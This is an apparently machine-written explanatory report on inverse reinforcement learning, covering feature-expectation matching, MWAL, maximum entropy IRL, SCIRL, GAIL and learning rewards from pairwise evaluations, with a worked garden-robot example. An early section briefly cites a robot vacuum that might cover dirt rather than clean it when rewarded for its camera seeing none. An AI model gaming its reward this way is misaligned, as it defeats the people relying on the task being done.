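# Inverse reinforcement learning from pairwise and ranked evaluations, compared with feature-expectation matching

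## Rewards, demonstrations and evaluators

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from evidence about what someone wants. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as it can. The usual form of IRL goes back to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), where the evidence is the behaviour of an agent that already acts optimally.

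Much of the work since then has also relied on demonstrations. An expert performs the task, and the learner looks for a reward that explains the performance. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) relaxed this aim with feature-expectation matching, in which the learner only has to accumulate the same measured features as the expert, on average, whether or not it recovers the expert's reward. Another approach doesn't require anyone to perform the task. A judge compares, ranks or scores pieces of behaviour, and the learner fits a reward that agrees with the judgments.

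Both approaches exist because reward functions are hard to write by hand. In Abbeel and Ng's example of highway driving, a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane position, distance from pedestrians and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but did not believe they could state the weights. They add in a footnote that the true reward is perhaps "personal happiness", which is hard to express as a function of road conditions. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists further problems. A robot vacuum cleaner whose reward depends on its camera seeing no dirt may cover the dirt up. A policy for treating cancer should avoid the patient's death above all else, but an infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms, so someone has to pick an arbitrary finite number.

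### States, policies and returns

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, a probability for each state that might come next. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. An MDP also has a distribution over starting states, a discount factor and a reward function. The inverse problem specifies all of these except the reward function.

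A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. A trajectory is the sequence of states visited and actions taken in one recorded run. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.35. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the process never ends. Because the environment or the policy may be random, one policy can produce many different trajectories, so the value of a policy is its average return. A policy is optimal if no other has a higher value.

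For example, a robot can take one of three routes across a garden. Each step reduces the owner's reward by a, and each flowerbed the robot crosses reduces it by b. The true values are a = 1 and b = 3.

| Route | Steps | Flowerbeds crossed | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Every route ends after a few steps, so discounting is unnecessary. A cost is a negative reward, so the return of route A is −4. The robot has the map and can count steps and beds, but it doesn't know a and b. The owner can help by walking across the garden, or by watching the robot and judging its routes.

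### Rewards built from features

With thousands of states, a learner cannot feasibly estimate a separate reward for each one. Designers usually describe states by a short list of measured properties, called features and written φ, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r = w·φ. In Abbeel and Ng's driving example, the features might record whether the car has just hit another car or whether it is in the middle lane. Features can also describe actions without changing the method. The designer supplies φ, so the learner has to estimate only the weights w.

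The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy accumulates on average:

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

Here sₜ is the state at step t, and E is the average over the trajectories that π produces. The value of the policy then follows in one line:

value of π = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) ] = w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w·μ(π)

The middle step holds because the weights are the same at every moment of every trajectory, so they can be factored out of both the sum and the average. In the garden, the two features are steps and beds, and the weights are (−a, −b) = (−1, −3). Route A has feature totals (4, 0), so its value is −1 × 4 − 3 × 0 = −4. A robot that chooses between A and B by tossing a coin at the gate has feature expectations (3, ½) and a value of −4.5, halfway between the values of the two routes.

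Both approaches use this identity. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every possible w, so a learner can match an expert's μ without knowing what the expert cares about. The same algebra applies to a single recorded run. Wirth and Fürnkranz, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the utility of any sequence of states and actions as w times its own discounted feature total, so a judge who compares two runs is in effect comparing two weighted sums. This assumes that φ is complete. If the garden's owner also minds noise, and φ has no feature for noise, no choice of a and b can express that preference.

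### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

The inverse problem starts from the MDP without its reward function and from an expert's policy, or from a sample of the expert's trajectories. The task is to find a reward function under which that policy is optimal. Ng and Russell characterised the whole set of such rewards for a finite number of states. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result. Let R be the list of rewards, one per state. Let P be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows the observed policy, and Pₐ the same table when it takes action a everywhere. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

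(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

In the formula, (I − γP)⁻¹R is the value of each state to an agent that follows the observed policy. Multiplying it by P gives the average value of the next state if the agent does as observed, and multiplying it by Pₐ gives the same average if the agent takes action a instead. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, no single departure from the observed policy leads to a higher average value. These constraints are linear in R, and a very large number of rewards can satisfy them.

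The reward R = 0 makes every policy optimal, including the observed one, because every comparison becomes 0 ≥ 0. A reward of c in every state has the same effect, since each state is then worth c/(1 − γ) wherever the agent goes. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this surplus of solutions degeneracy. Requiring the observed policy to be the *only* optimal one rules out R = 0, but Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a walk-through of the paper, points out that rewards arbitrarily close to zero still pass.

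So Ng and Russell choose, among all the rewards that fit, the one that maximises the total margin by which the observed action beats the next-best action, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards, weighted by λ. A standard linear program solves this. Above a certain threshold for λ, the solution reverts to R = 0, so Vaidyanath advises setting λ just below that threshold. The method gives a definite and sensible-looking answer, but the choice among the candidates comes from the designer's preference for wide margins and small rewards, and nothing in the expert's behaviour supports it.

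Amin and Singh give three reasons why observed behaviour does not identify a unique reward. First, a constant reward makes all behaviour optimal. Second, multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount in every state, doesn't change what the agent does, so the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) for four states are equivalent. Third, two rewards that differ in more than units may both favour the observed behaviour in the one environment where the learner saw it. Amin and Singh regard the second cause as superficial. The third is the serious one, and they show that observing the agent in further, well-chosen environments can reduce it.

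Their result about adding a constant holds for discounted problems that never end, but not for the garden, where routes end and differ in length. Suppose the owner's reward for each step rises by 2, from −1 to +1. Route A now returns 4, B returns −1 and C returns 7, so the longest route becomes the best. A bonus per step favors longer routes. Doubling both a and b never changes which route is best, in the garden or in any other problem.

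Ambiguity in the inferred reward matters mainly when someone uses that reward in a new setting. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, note that rewards which explain the same demonstrations equally well may lead to different policies once the environment or the constraints change, so the learner needs another criterion for choosing which policy to deploy. The ambiguity persists in recent work. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) presents IRL with a linear reward as a search for weights whose best policy matches the expert's feature counts, and notes that a reward of all zeros also explains the behaviour.

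*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) describes a simple way to rule out the zero reward. The method takes trajectories that are almost certainly bad, such as those of a policy that acts at random, and chooses the reward under which the expert outscores them by the widest margin. The zero reward is excluded because it scores all trajectories equally. This approach adds a comparison, a statement that one piece of behaviour is better than another, which an evaluator can supply directly.

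### Performing the task and judging it

A demonstrator has to be able to do the task, whereas an evaluator needs only to recognise good work. Someone who could not land a helicopter may still be able to tell which of two landings was smoother. When learning from demonstrations, the learner assumes that the demonstrator is trying to maximise some reward (Abbeel and Ng add "without necessarily succeeding") and treats the behaviour as evidence of that reward.

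The two jobs also differ in who produces the behaviour. In IRL from demonstrations, as Wirth and colleagues describe it, the expert supplies the trajectories. With an evaluator, the algorithm generates them, revises its estimate after the evaluator responds, and then generates more. The evaluator therefore sees bad behaviour as well as good, and the algorithm has to decide which runs are worth a person's time. Wirth and colleagues conclude that methods restricted to an expert's trajectories cannot improve on the demonstrations, because they cannot get feedback on anything new. That seems a little too strong, since a learner that inferred the underlying reward despite a demonstrator's random slips could plan a better route than any it had watched. Wirth and colleagues also mention methods that allow for imperfect demonstrations. Such a learner still cannot check its guess about the reward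 by asking for feedback.

Demonstrations and evaluations differ less as evidence than demonstrating and evaluating do as jobs. Wirth and Fürnkranz treat a demonstration as an implicit preference for what the expert did over everything else the expert could have done. If the garden's owner walks route A, the walk counts as two judgments, A over B and A over C. People's demonstrations may not show this much, since the owner may never have noticed route B.

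Evaluation comes in three forms:

- A *pairwise choice* names the better of two items. Shown A and B, the owner picks A.
- A *ranking* puts several items in order: A, then B, then C.
- A *score* gives each item a number, say 8 out of 10 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C.

Each form contains the information in the ones above it. Scores imply a ranking, and a ranking of n items implies n(n − 1)/2 pairwise choices, or three for the garden and 45 for a list of ten. But nobody can tell from pairwise choices alone that B falls short of A by less than C falls short of B, so in principle scores hold the most information. Wirth and colleagues doubt whether people can convey the extra information reliably. They cite experiments by Kupcsik and others in which a mixture of preference and numerical questions gave better performance, but they ask for more tests with human subjects before drawing a conclusion.

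Evaluators can judge single actions or whole trajectories. Judging a single action is demanding because it requires a sense of the action's long-term consequences. Whole trajectories are easier for a person to judge because the outcomes are visible, and Wirth and colleagues found this to be the most widely used form. However, it makes the algorithm's task harder, since a verdict against a trajectory doesn't identify which part was at fault. As of 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle comparisons between trajectories with different starting points, where the evaluator may be reacting to the situation rather than the behaviour.

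Evaluators also make mistakes, contradict themselves and sometimes cannot decide. Wirth and Fürnkranz distinguish indifference, where two runs are equally good, from incomparability, where they are neither equal nor is one better. An owner who feels strongly about both flowers and delays might find routes B and C incomparable. A reward of the form w·φ cannot represent that judgment, because it gives every route a single number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

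### Three overlapping names

Research on learning from evaluators goes by several names. *Inverse reinforcement learning from evaluations* is named for its goal, recovering a reward function. It includes the 2006 formulation, IRLE, in which an evaluator compares pairs of policies. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* is named for the kind of data it uses, relative judgments instead of numerical rewards. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is named for the source of its data, and usually means fitting a reward model to people's judgments and then training a policy against that model.

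In their survey, Wirth and colleagues divide preference-based methods by what the algorithm learns. Some methods learn a policy directly from the preferences, and some learn to predict which of two actions the evaluator would prefer. The rest learn a utility function, which assigns a number to each trajectory or each state and action, and then look for a policy that maximises it. Only this last group resembles IRL, and Wirth and Fürnkranz had already noted that learning a utility function from preferences can count as "preference-based inverse reinforcement learning". Wirth and colleagues avoid calling the learned function a "reward", partly because the estimate may change as the evaluator's criterion does, and partly because the evaluator's real criterion may depend on history in ways that no function of the current state can reproduce. Their table of utility-based methods includes the 2017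 work of Christiano and colleagues, a common point of reference for RLHF, alongside older methods from robotics.

The terms "IRL", "preference-based" and "human feedback" overlap only partly. A method that ranks policies without estimating a reward is preference-based but is not IRL. Marks out of ten from a person are human feedback, though not, strictly, preferences. Some authors also reserve the term IRL for learning from demonstrations. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022), for example, defines IRL algorithms as those that infer a reward function explaining an expert's demonstrations, which excludes learning from evaluators.

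## Matching an expert's feature expectations

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng introduced a search procedure based on the fact that a policy's value equals w·μ(π). Their algorithm guesses the reward in every round, but only to move the learner's feature expectations towards the expert's.

### The search, step by step

The algorithm needs an MDP without its reward function, a list of k features that each lie between 0 and 1, some expert trajectories, and a reinforcement-learning routine that can find the best policy for any reward. It begins by estimating the expert's feature expectations, μ_E. With m recorded trajectories, the estimate is the average of their discounted feature totals:

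μ̂_E = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the state at step t of trajectory i. Recordings have to stop somewhere, but discounting keeps the missing tail small. With γ = 0.9, a recording of 44 steps misses at most 0.1 of any feature's total. As Toussaint (2024), in the lecture slides *Inverse RL*, points out, μ̂_E is the only information that the algorithm takes from the demonstrations. The search then runs as follows:

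1. Pick any policy π₀ and compute its feature expectations μ₀.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that put the expert as far as possible ahead of every policy found so far. The margin is t = max_w minⱼ w·(μ_E − μⱼ).
3. If t is at most ε, a tolerance that the designer sets, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the optimal policy for the reward w·φ, compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

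Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step because it looks for a reward that would explain why the expert acted differently from every policy on the list. Step 4 finds the policy that does best under that reward. The search ends when no weights make the expert outperform every policy on the list by more than ε.

The result is a list of policies, and which of them comes within ε of the expert can depend on the true weights. Abbeel and Ng suggest either having a person inspect the policies and pick one, or having the learner mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. Mixing policies averages their feature expectations, so the learner solves for the mixture whose feature expectations are closest to μ_E. This mixture needs at most k + 1 policies.

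Abbeel and Ng give two versions of step 2. In the *max-margin* version, the learner solves the quadratic program that a support vector machine uses to separate two classes of points, here the expert's feature expectations and those of the policies found so far. The *projection* version needs no solver. It tracks a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of some mixture of the policies so far, and sets w = μ_E − μ̄. After finding the best policy for those weights, it draws a line from μ̄ to the new policy's feature expectations and moves μ̄ to the point on that line nearest μ_E. The distance between μ̄ and μ_E is then t. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the two versions converged at similar rates, with projection slightly ahead.

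### Why close features mean close values

Suppose the search produces a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights w* sum to at most 1, so the length of w* is also at most 1. Then

|value of π̃ − value of expert| = |w*·μ(π̃) − w*·μ_E| = |w*·(μ(π̃) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε

The first inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. The bound depends on w* only through its length, so it holds for every weight vector of length at most 1.

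The search also ends reasonably soon. Both versions stop after at most

n = O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds. In the projection version, each new policy is the best one for the direction that points from μ̄ to μ_E. The expert is one of the policies it had to beat, so it lies at least as far along that direction as μ_E does, and the line to it must pass closer to μ_E than μ̄ was. While the gap exceeds ε, each round multiplies it by at most √k/√(k + (1 − γ)²ε²), and the gap starts no larger than √k/(1 − γ).

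Since μ̂_E is an estimate, the learner also needs enough demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng show that

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories are enough for the value bound to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the largest value any policy could have, the formula asks for about 12,000 trajectories. That is a worst-case figure, and their experiments needed far fewer.

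In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng divided a grid of 16,384 cells into 64 regions, gave a few regions a positive reward and made each move fail 30% of the time. The learner approached the expert's performance after a few trajectories. Methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more, and some never reached that level. Abbeel and Ng attribute the difference to the reward being more compact than the policy, since the reward has only 64 numbers and a policy has to choose an action for every cell.

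If the true reward contains something that the features φ leave out, the extra loss can grow in proportion to the largest error that the omission causes in any state. Using a separate feature for every state and action would avoid this problem, but it would make k very large, and both bounds grow with k.

### The garden from a demonstration

Suppose the garden's owner walks route A every time. Counting steps first and flowerbeds second, μ_E = (4, 0). Let the robot's first policy be route C, at (7, 0). The projection version proceeds like this:

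- The first weights are (4, 0) − (7, 0) = (−3, 0), a reward that penalises steps and ignores flowerbeds. The best route under it is B, at (2, 1).
- The line from C to B passes closest to (4, 0) at about (4.12, 0.58), which the robot could achieve by taking B 58% of the time and C otherwise. The new weights are (−0.12, −0.58), so a flowerbed counts five times as much as a step. With a step costing 1, A now costs 4, while B and C both cost 7. The best route is A.
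- Route A's feature expectations equal the owner's, the gap falls to zero, and the search stops.

The robot now behaves exactly as the owner does, but its last reward has b = 5a, while the owner's true reward has b = 3a. More walks along route A would not correct this. Route A is the best choice whenever 4a ≤ 2a + b and 4a ≤ 7a, so for any owner who dislikes steps at all, the demonstration shows only that b ≥ 2a. With a = 1, b could be 3, 5 or 100. If the robot had started with route A, the search would have ended immediately without producing a reward.

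The error matters if the robot moves to another garden. Suppose it can walk around a flowerbed there in eight steps or cross it in four. The owner would cross, because the total penalty is 7 for crossing and 8 for going around. A robot using the learned weights would go around, because those weights give crossing a penalty of 9.

In the projection version, the weights point along the remaining gap to the expert's feature expectations, so they reflect where the search last fell short and need not resemble the true reward. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm reproduced the character of all five. Most of the weights made intuitive sense, such as a positive weight on collisions when the driver sought them. But when the driver stayed in the middle lane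 and ignored all other cars, the weights were −0.51 for the right lane, −0.28 for the left lane and about −0.01 for driving off the road on either side. A driver with that reward would rather leave the road than change lanes. The demonstrator never left the middle lane, so the demonstration showed no such preference.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

The value bound works in both directions. A learner that matches a good expert is nearly as good, and a learner that matches a bad one is nearly as bad. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), removed the upper limit by assuming that the designer knows the sign of each feature. They write every feature so that more of it is better, which means that the true weights cannot be negative, and scale the weights to sum to 1. The learner then looks for the mixture of policies ψ that has the largest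 lead over the expert under the least favourable weights:

v* = max_ψ min_w [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]

Matching an expert's feature expectations can be treated as a two-player zero-sum game. The learner chooses a mixture of policies, and an opponent chooses the feature weights that minimize the mixture's advantage over the expert. The value of the game, v*, is never negative, because the order of moves doesn't affect it (von Neumann's minimax theorem), and if the opponent chose first, the learner could reply with the optimal policy for those weights, which the expert cannot beat. If some mixture beats the expert on every feature, v* is positive and the learner is certain to do better than the expert, up to the approximation error.

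Their algorithm, MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), starts with equal weights on all features. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights and compares that policy's feature totals with the expert's. It then shrinks each feature's weight in proportion to how well the policy did on that feature, so the next round gives relatively more weight to the features on which the policy did worse. It returns an equal mixture of all the policies. The number of rounds grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for the projection algorithm. The number of demonstrations it needs also grows only with ln k, though Syed and Schapire believe the same analysis would apply to the projection algorithm.

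"A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning" compared MWAL with the projection algorithm in a driving simulator with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator deliberately drove slowly and badly, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The projection algorithm reproduced those rates exactly, while MWAL drove at medium speed with no collisions or off-road events. With a fast demonstrator who was indifferent to collisions, MWAL matched the demonstrator's speed and reduced collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second.

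MWAL also drove at medium speed without collisions when it had no demonstrations. Much of the improvement in this simulator therefore came from the designer's knowledge that crashes are bad. Klein, Geist and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (2012), remark that these features were so informative that random positive weights gave acceptable driving. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative. But doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and MWAL goes back to mimicking the expert.

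### Maximum entropy

Feature matching leaves the learner's behaviour ambiguous too, because many policies and mixtures can have the same feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng's method has no principle for choosing among them. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the probability distribution over trajectories that has the greatest entropy among those that match the expert's feature expectations. Entropy, −Σ P log P, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Any other choice would favour some trajectories for reasons the features don't support.

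Write f_ζ for the feature totals of a trajectory ζ, and f̃ for the expert's average totals. The task is to maximise the entropy subject to Σ P(ζ)f_ζ = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. Attach a multiplier to each constraint, w to the first and ν to the second, and set the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + w·f_ζ + ν = 0, so P(ζ) = exp(w·f_ζ)/Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f_ζ) over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers w serve as reward weights. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra unit of return makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

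To fit w, the learner maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrations:

L(w) = w·f̃ − log Z(w)

The gradient of the first term is f̃. For the second term, differentiating log Z(w) gives (1/Z(w)) Σ f_ζ exp(w·f_ζ), which is Σ P(ζ)f_ζ, the average features under the model. Therefore

∇L(w) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ)f_ζ

The gradient is the expert's feature expectations minus the model's. If the model crosses more flowerbeds than the expert, gradient ascent lowers the weight on flowerbeds. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the feature expectations match, and Abbeel and Ng's value guarantee applies. When each action has only one possible outcome, every local maximum of L is a global maximum, so gradient ascent can find it. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

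Large problems have too many trajectories to list, so the algorithm computes the expected number of visits to each state under the model. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the probability of each action in each state, then forwards from the start to add up the expected visits.

This model can learn from a demonstrator's mistakes. Suppose the garden's owner makes 1,000 walks, taking A 705 times, B 260 times and C 35 times. Under the model, the ratio of A to C is exp(3a) and the ratio of A to B is exp(b − 2a). Solving gives a = 1 and b = 3, the true values. The occasional lapses make it possible to infer the trade-off, which perfect walks did not, provided the owner errs in just the way the model assumes. If the owner always takes route A, the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow, so no finite weights maximize it.

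Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The GPS data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving over twelve weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, described by 22 features. The learner trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

| Model | Average share of route predicted | Trips at least 90% correct |
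|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice at each junction, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The gains over the junction-by-junction model are small but statistically significant. That model also has a structural flaw, because it divides probability among the options at each junction. If one of two roads later splits in two, and all three routes are equally good, the undivided route gets half the probability and the others get a quarter each. Maximum entropy gives each route a third.

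Learning preferences from routes now works at a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps application with 360 million parameters and 110 million trips, which improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

### Learning a reward without repeated planning

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and MWAL both solve a full planning problem in every round, which takes up most of the computing time. Klein and colleagues' SCIRL (structured classification-based IRL) avoids this. It uses separate feature expectations for each state-action pair. The vector μ_E(s, a) is the discounted feature total from taking action a in state s and then acting as the expert does. The long-run value of that action is w·μ_E(s, a), by the same identity as before.

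An expert who acts optimally chooses the action with the highest value in each state. Similarly, a linear classifier scores each label with a weighted sum of numbers and chooses the label with the highest score. SCIRL therefore treats states as inputs, actions as labels and μ_E(s, a) as the numbers to weight. It trains the classifier to predict the expert's actions, then uses the learned weights w in the reward w·φ. Estimating μ_E(s, a) requires evaluating only the expert's policy, which is much easier than finding optimal policies for a series of rewards.

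Klein and colleagues prove a bound on how far the expert falls short of optimal under the learned reward. The shortfall, averaged over the states the expert visits, is at most

C/(1 − γ) · ( ε_Q + ε_c · 2γ‖R‖/(1 − γ) )

where ε_c is how often the classifier predicts the wrong action, ε_Q measures the error in the estimated action values, ‖R‖ is the largest reward in absolute value, and C measures how far other policies can stray from the states that the expert visits. A reward of zero would satisfy the bound trivially, but a classifier with zero weights can only guess at random, so training is very unlikely to produce one.

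To estimate μ_E(s, a) for an action that the expert never took, the learner needs a model of the environment or trials of other actions. When it has only the expert's trajectories, Klein and colleagues assume that a wrong action only delays the expert's progress by one step, so its feature expectation is γ times that of the right action. Under this assumption, which their guarantee does not cover, the right action scores higher by (1 − γ)w·μ_E(s, a). The classifier then only has to find weights that give high value to whatever the expert went on to do, and a constant positive reward would satisfy that condition.

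SCIRL with the shortcut still worked in the highway simulator. After about 100 observed moves, it matched the projection algorithm, which used exact information about the environment, and it ran roughly a hundred times faster. An ordinary classifier did worse with 400 moves than SCIRL with about ten. Later work on learning from evaluators' scores used both SCIRL and the projection algorithm as baselines.

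SCIRL outputs a reward, and Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013) point out that an IRL algorithm still has to solve an MDP to obtain a policy, so SCIRL saves computation only while learning the reward. Researchers are still working on replacing repeated planning with standard prediction methods. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) fit rewards using classification and regression.

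### From a few features to the whole distribution

Feature expectations are a summary of something more detailed. A policy's occupancy measure records how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Multiplying each entry by its features, adding up and dividing by 1 − γ gives μ(π). Two policies can therefore have different occupancy measures and the same feature expectations. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, write learning from demonstrations as a contest over occupancy measures:

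min_π max_c Σ (d_π(s, a) − d_E(s, a)) c(s, a)

Here d_E is the expert's occupancy measure, and c is a cost function from some permitted class. The learner tries to do at least as well as the expert under every permitted cost. If the class contains only weighted sums of k features, the learner can achieve this by matching the expert's k feature totals. If the class contains every bounded function of states and actions, the learner has to match the expert's whole occupancy measure.

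Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, takes this second approach. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the expert's states and actions from the learner's, and the learner changes its policy until the discriminator can no longer separate them. Toussaint notes the similarity between the older max-margin search and this kind of adversarial training. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes Abbeel and Ng's loop in the same terms, with one part building a classifier that distinguishes the expert from every policy so far and the other looking for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert.

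GAIL removes the need for a short list of hand-picked features, but a learner that matches everything also copies the expert's mistakes and habits that the expert doesn't care about. Junca and Leiva note that the GAIL problem is neither convex in one player's choices nor concave in the other's, so less is known about where training ends up.

The proposed method keeps the problem convex-concave, which makes it possible to prove how fast the method converges. It also penalises cost functions that stray from a prior guess. Without this penalty, it reduces to an earlier form of apprenticeship learning. In numerical experiments, the penalty was critical to both the learned costs and the learned policies.

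The prior guess determines whatever the demonstrations leave undecided, so a wrong guess can lead to a wrong answer. In the garden example, a guess of a = b = 1 makes route B better than route A, which conflicts with the owner's walks along route A if the owner always chooses the best route. A guess of a = 1 and b = 5 fits all of those walks, so more of them could not reveal an error in it.

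## Pairwise judgments as constraints on the reward

In Abbeel and Ng's search, each new policy adds a constraint on the reward, because the true weights must rate the expert at least as highly as that policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Evaluation* (da Silva, Costa and Lima, 2006) replaces the expert with an evaluator. In this formulation, IRLE, the learner presents two policies, the evaluator picks the better one, and that choice becomes a constraint on the weights.

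### From an answer to an inequality

The learner computes the feature expectations of two policies, μ′ and μ″, and passes them to the evaluator, who prefers one of them or is indifferent. Since the value of a policy is w·μ, each possible answer translates directly:

- μ′ is better: w·(μ′ − μ″) > 0
- μ″ is better: w·(μ′ − μ″) < 0
- indifferent: w·(μ′ − μ″) = 0

The weights that satisfy the equation form a flat surface through the origin. A strict preference places the true weights on one side of that surface, and indifference places them on it.

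Da Silva and colleagues define a solution as a set of weight vectors, each of which leads to a policy that the evaluator would not rank below any other. The learner does not have to find the true weights. If several actions are equally good under some weights, the learner chooses among them by a fixed order, so each weight vector leads to exactly one policy.

The search begins with all weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. Fixing the sum rules out the zero reward and removes the ambiguity of scale. Because the weights can't be negative, the designer must know whether each feature is good or bad, as in Syed and Schapire's MWAL. If all the features are bad, as with steps and flowerbeds, the designer reverses the signs and treats the weights as penalties. With three features, the starting region is a triangle, and at each corner one feature has all the weight.

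### The Incremental Feasibility Algorithm

The algorithm shrinks this region one constraint at a time:

1. List the vertices (corners) of the region of weights that satisfy every constraint so far.
2. For each vertex w, find the optimal policy for the reward w·φ and compute its feature expectations.
3. For every pair of vertices, ask the evaluator to compare the two policies, and turn the answer into a constraint.
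4. Drop any constraint that the whole region already satisfies. If none is left, stop and return the region.
5. Otherwise, add one of the new constraints and go back to step 1.

In step 4, the published algorithm keeps a constraint if it is "linearly independent" of the existing ones. Taken literally, this test would reject every new constraint, because the starting conditions w₁ ≥ 0, w₂ ≥ 0 and so on already span the weight space. This report instead follows the accompanying text, which describes the retained constraints as ones "not satisfied yet".

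The learner only has to examine the vertices because every other point in the region is a weighted average of them. But with k features there are k vertices at the start and k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so ten features require 45 comparisons in the first round. The algorithm also clears the constraints it did not choose in step 5, so a program that doesn't store the answers will repeat some questions. The learner must also solve a full planning problem for each vertex, which is the same step that slows down Abbeel and Ng's method.

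### The garden by comparison

In the garden, the penalties for a step (a) and a flowerbed (b) now sum to 1. The region is a line segment. At the end where only steps matter (a = 1, b = 0), the best route is B. At the end where only flowerbeds matter (a = 0, b = 1), A and C are equally good, and the robot breaks the tie in favour of A.

The robot therefore asks the owner to compare A with B. The owner prefers A, so 4a < 2a + b, which means b > 2a. The segment now runs from (⅓, ⅔) to (0, 1). At (⅓, ⅔), 4a and 2a + b both equal 4/3, so routes A and B tie, and the tie goes to A. The robot also chooses A at (0, 1), so it has nothing left to compare and stops.

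The robot learned the right route from one question, but it learned no more about the owner than it would have from walks along route A. If the robot averages the two ends of the segment, it gets (1/6, 5/6), or b = 5a. This happens to be the ratio that the projection algorithm reached, and it leads to the same mistake in the second garden.

A different tie-breaking rule would have given the robot more information. Suppose the rule picks C over A when only flowerbeds matter. The first comparison is then between B and C. The owner prefers B, which costs 5 while C costs 7, so 2a + b < 7a and b < 5a. The segment now ends at (1/6, 5/6), where A is the best route, so the next comparison is between A and B, which gives b > 2a as before. These two answers place b between 2a and 5a, and the midpoint of the remaining segment happens to give the true ratio, b = 3a. The upper limit came from comparing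 two routes that the owner would never take. The algorithm found this limit by accident, since it searches only for differences that could change the best policy.

### What the algorithm guarantees

Theorem 1 of the paper assumes that some weight vector w*, non-negative and summing to 1, ranks all policies exactly as the evaluator does. Under that assumption, every weight vector in the returned region leads to a policy that the evaluator ranks at the top.

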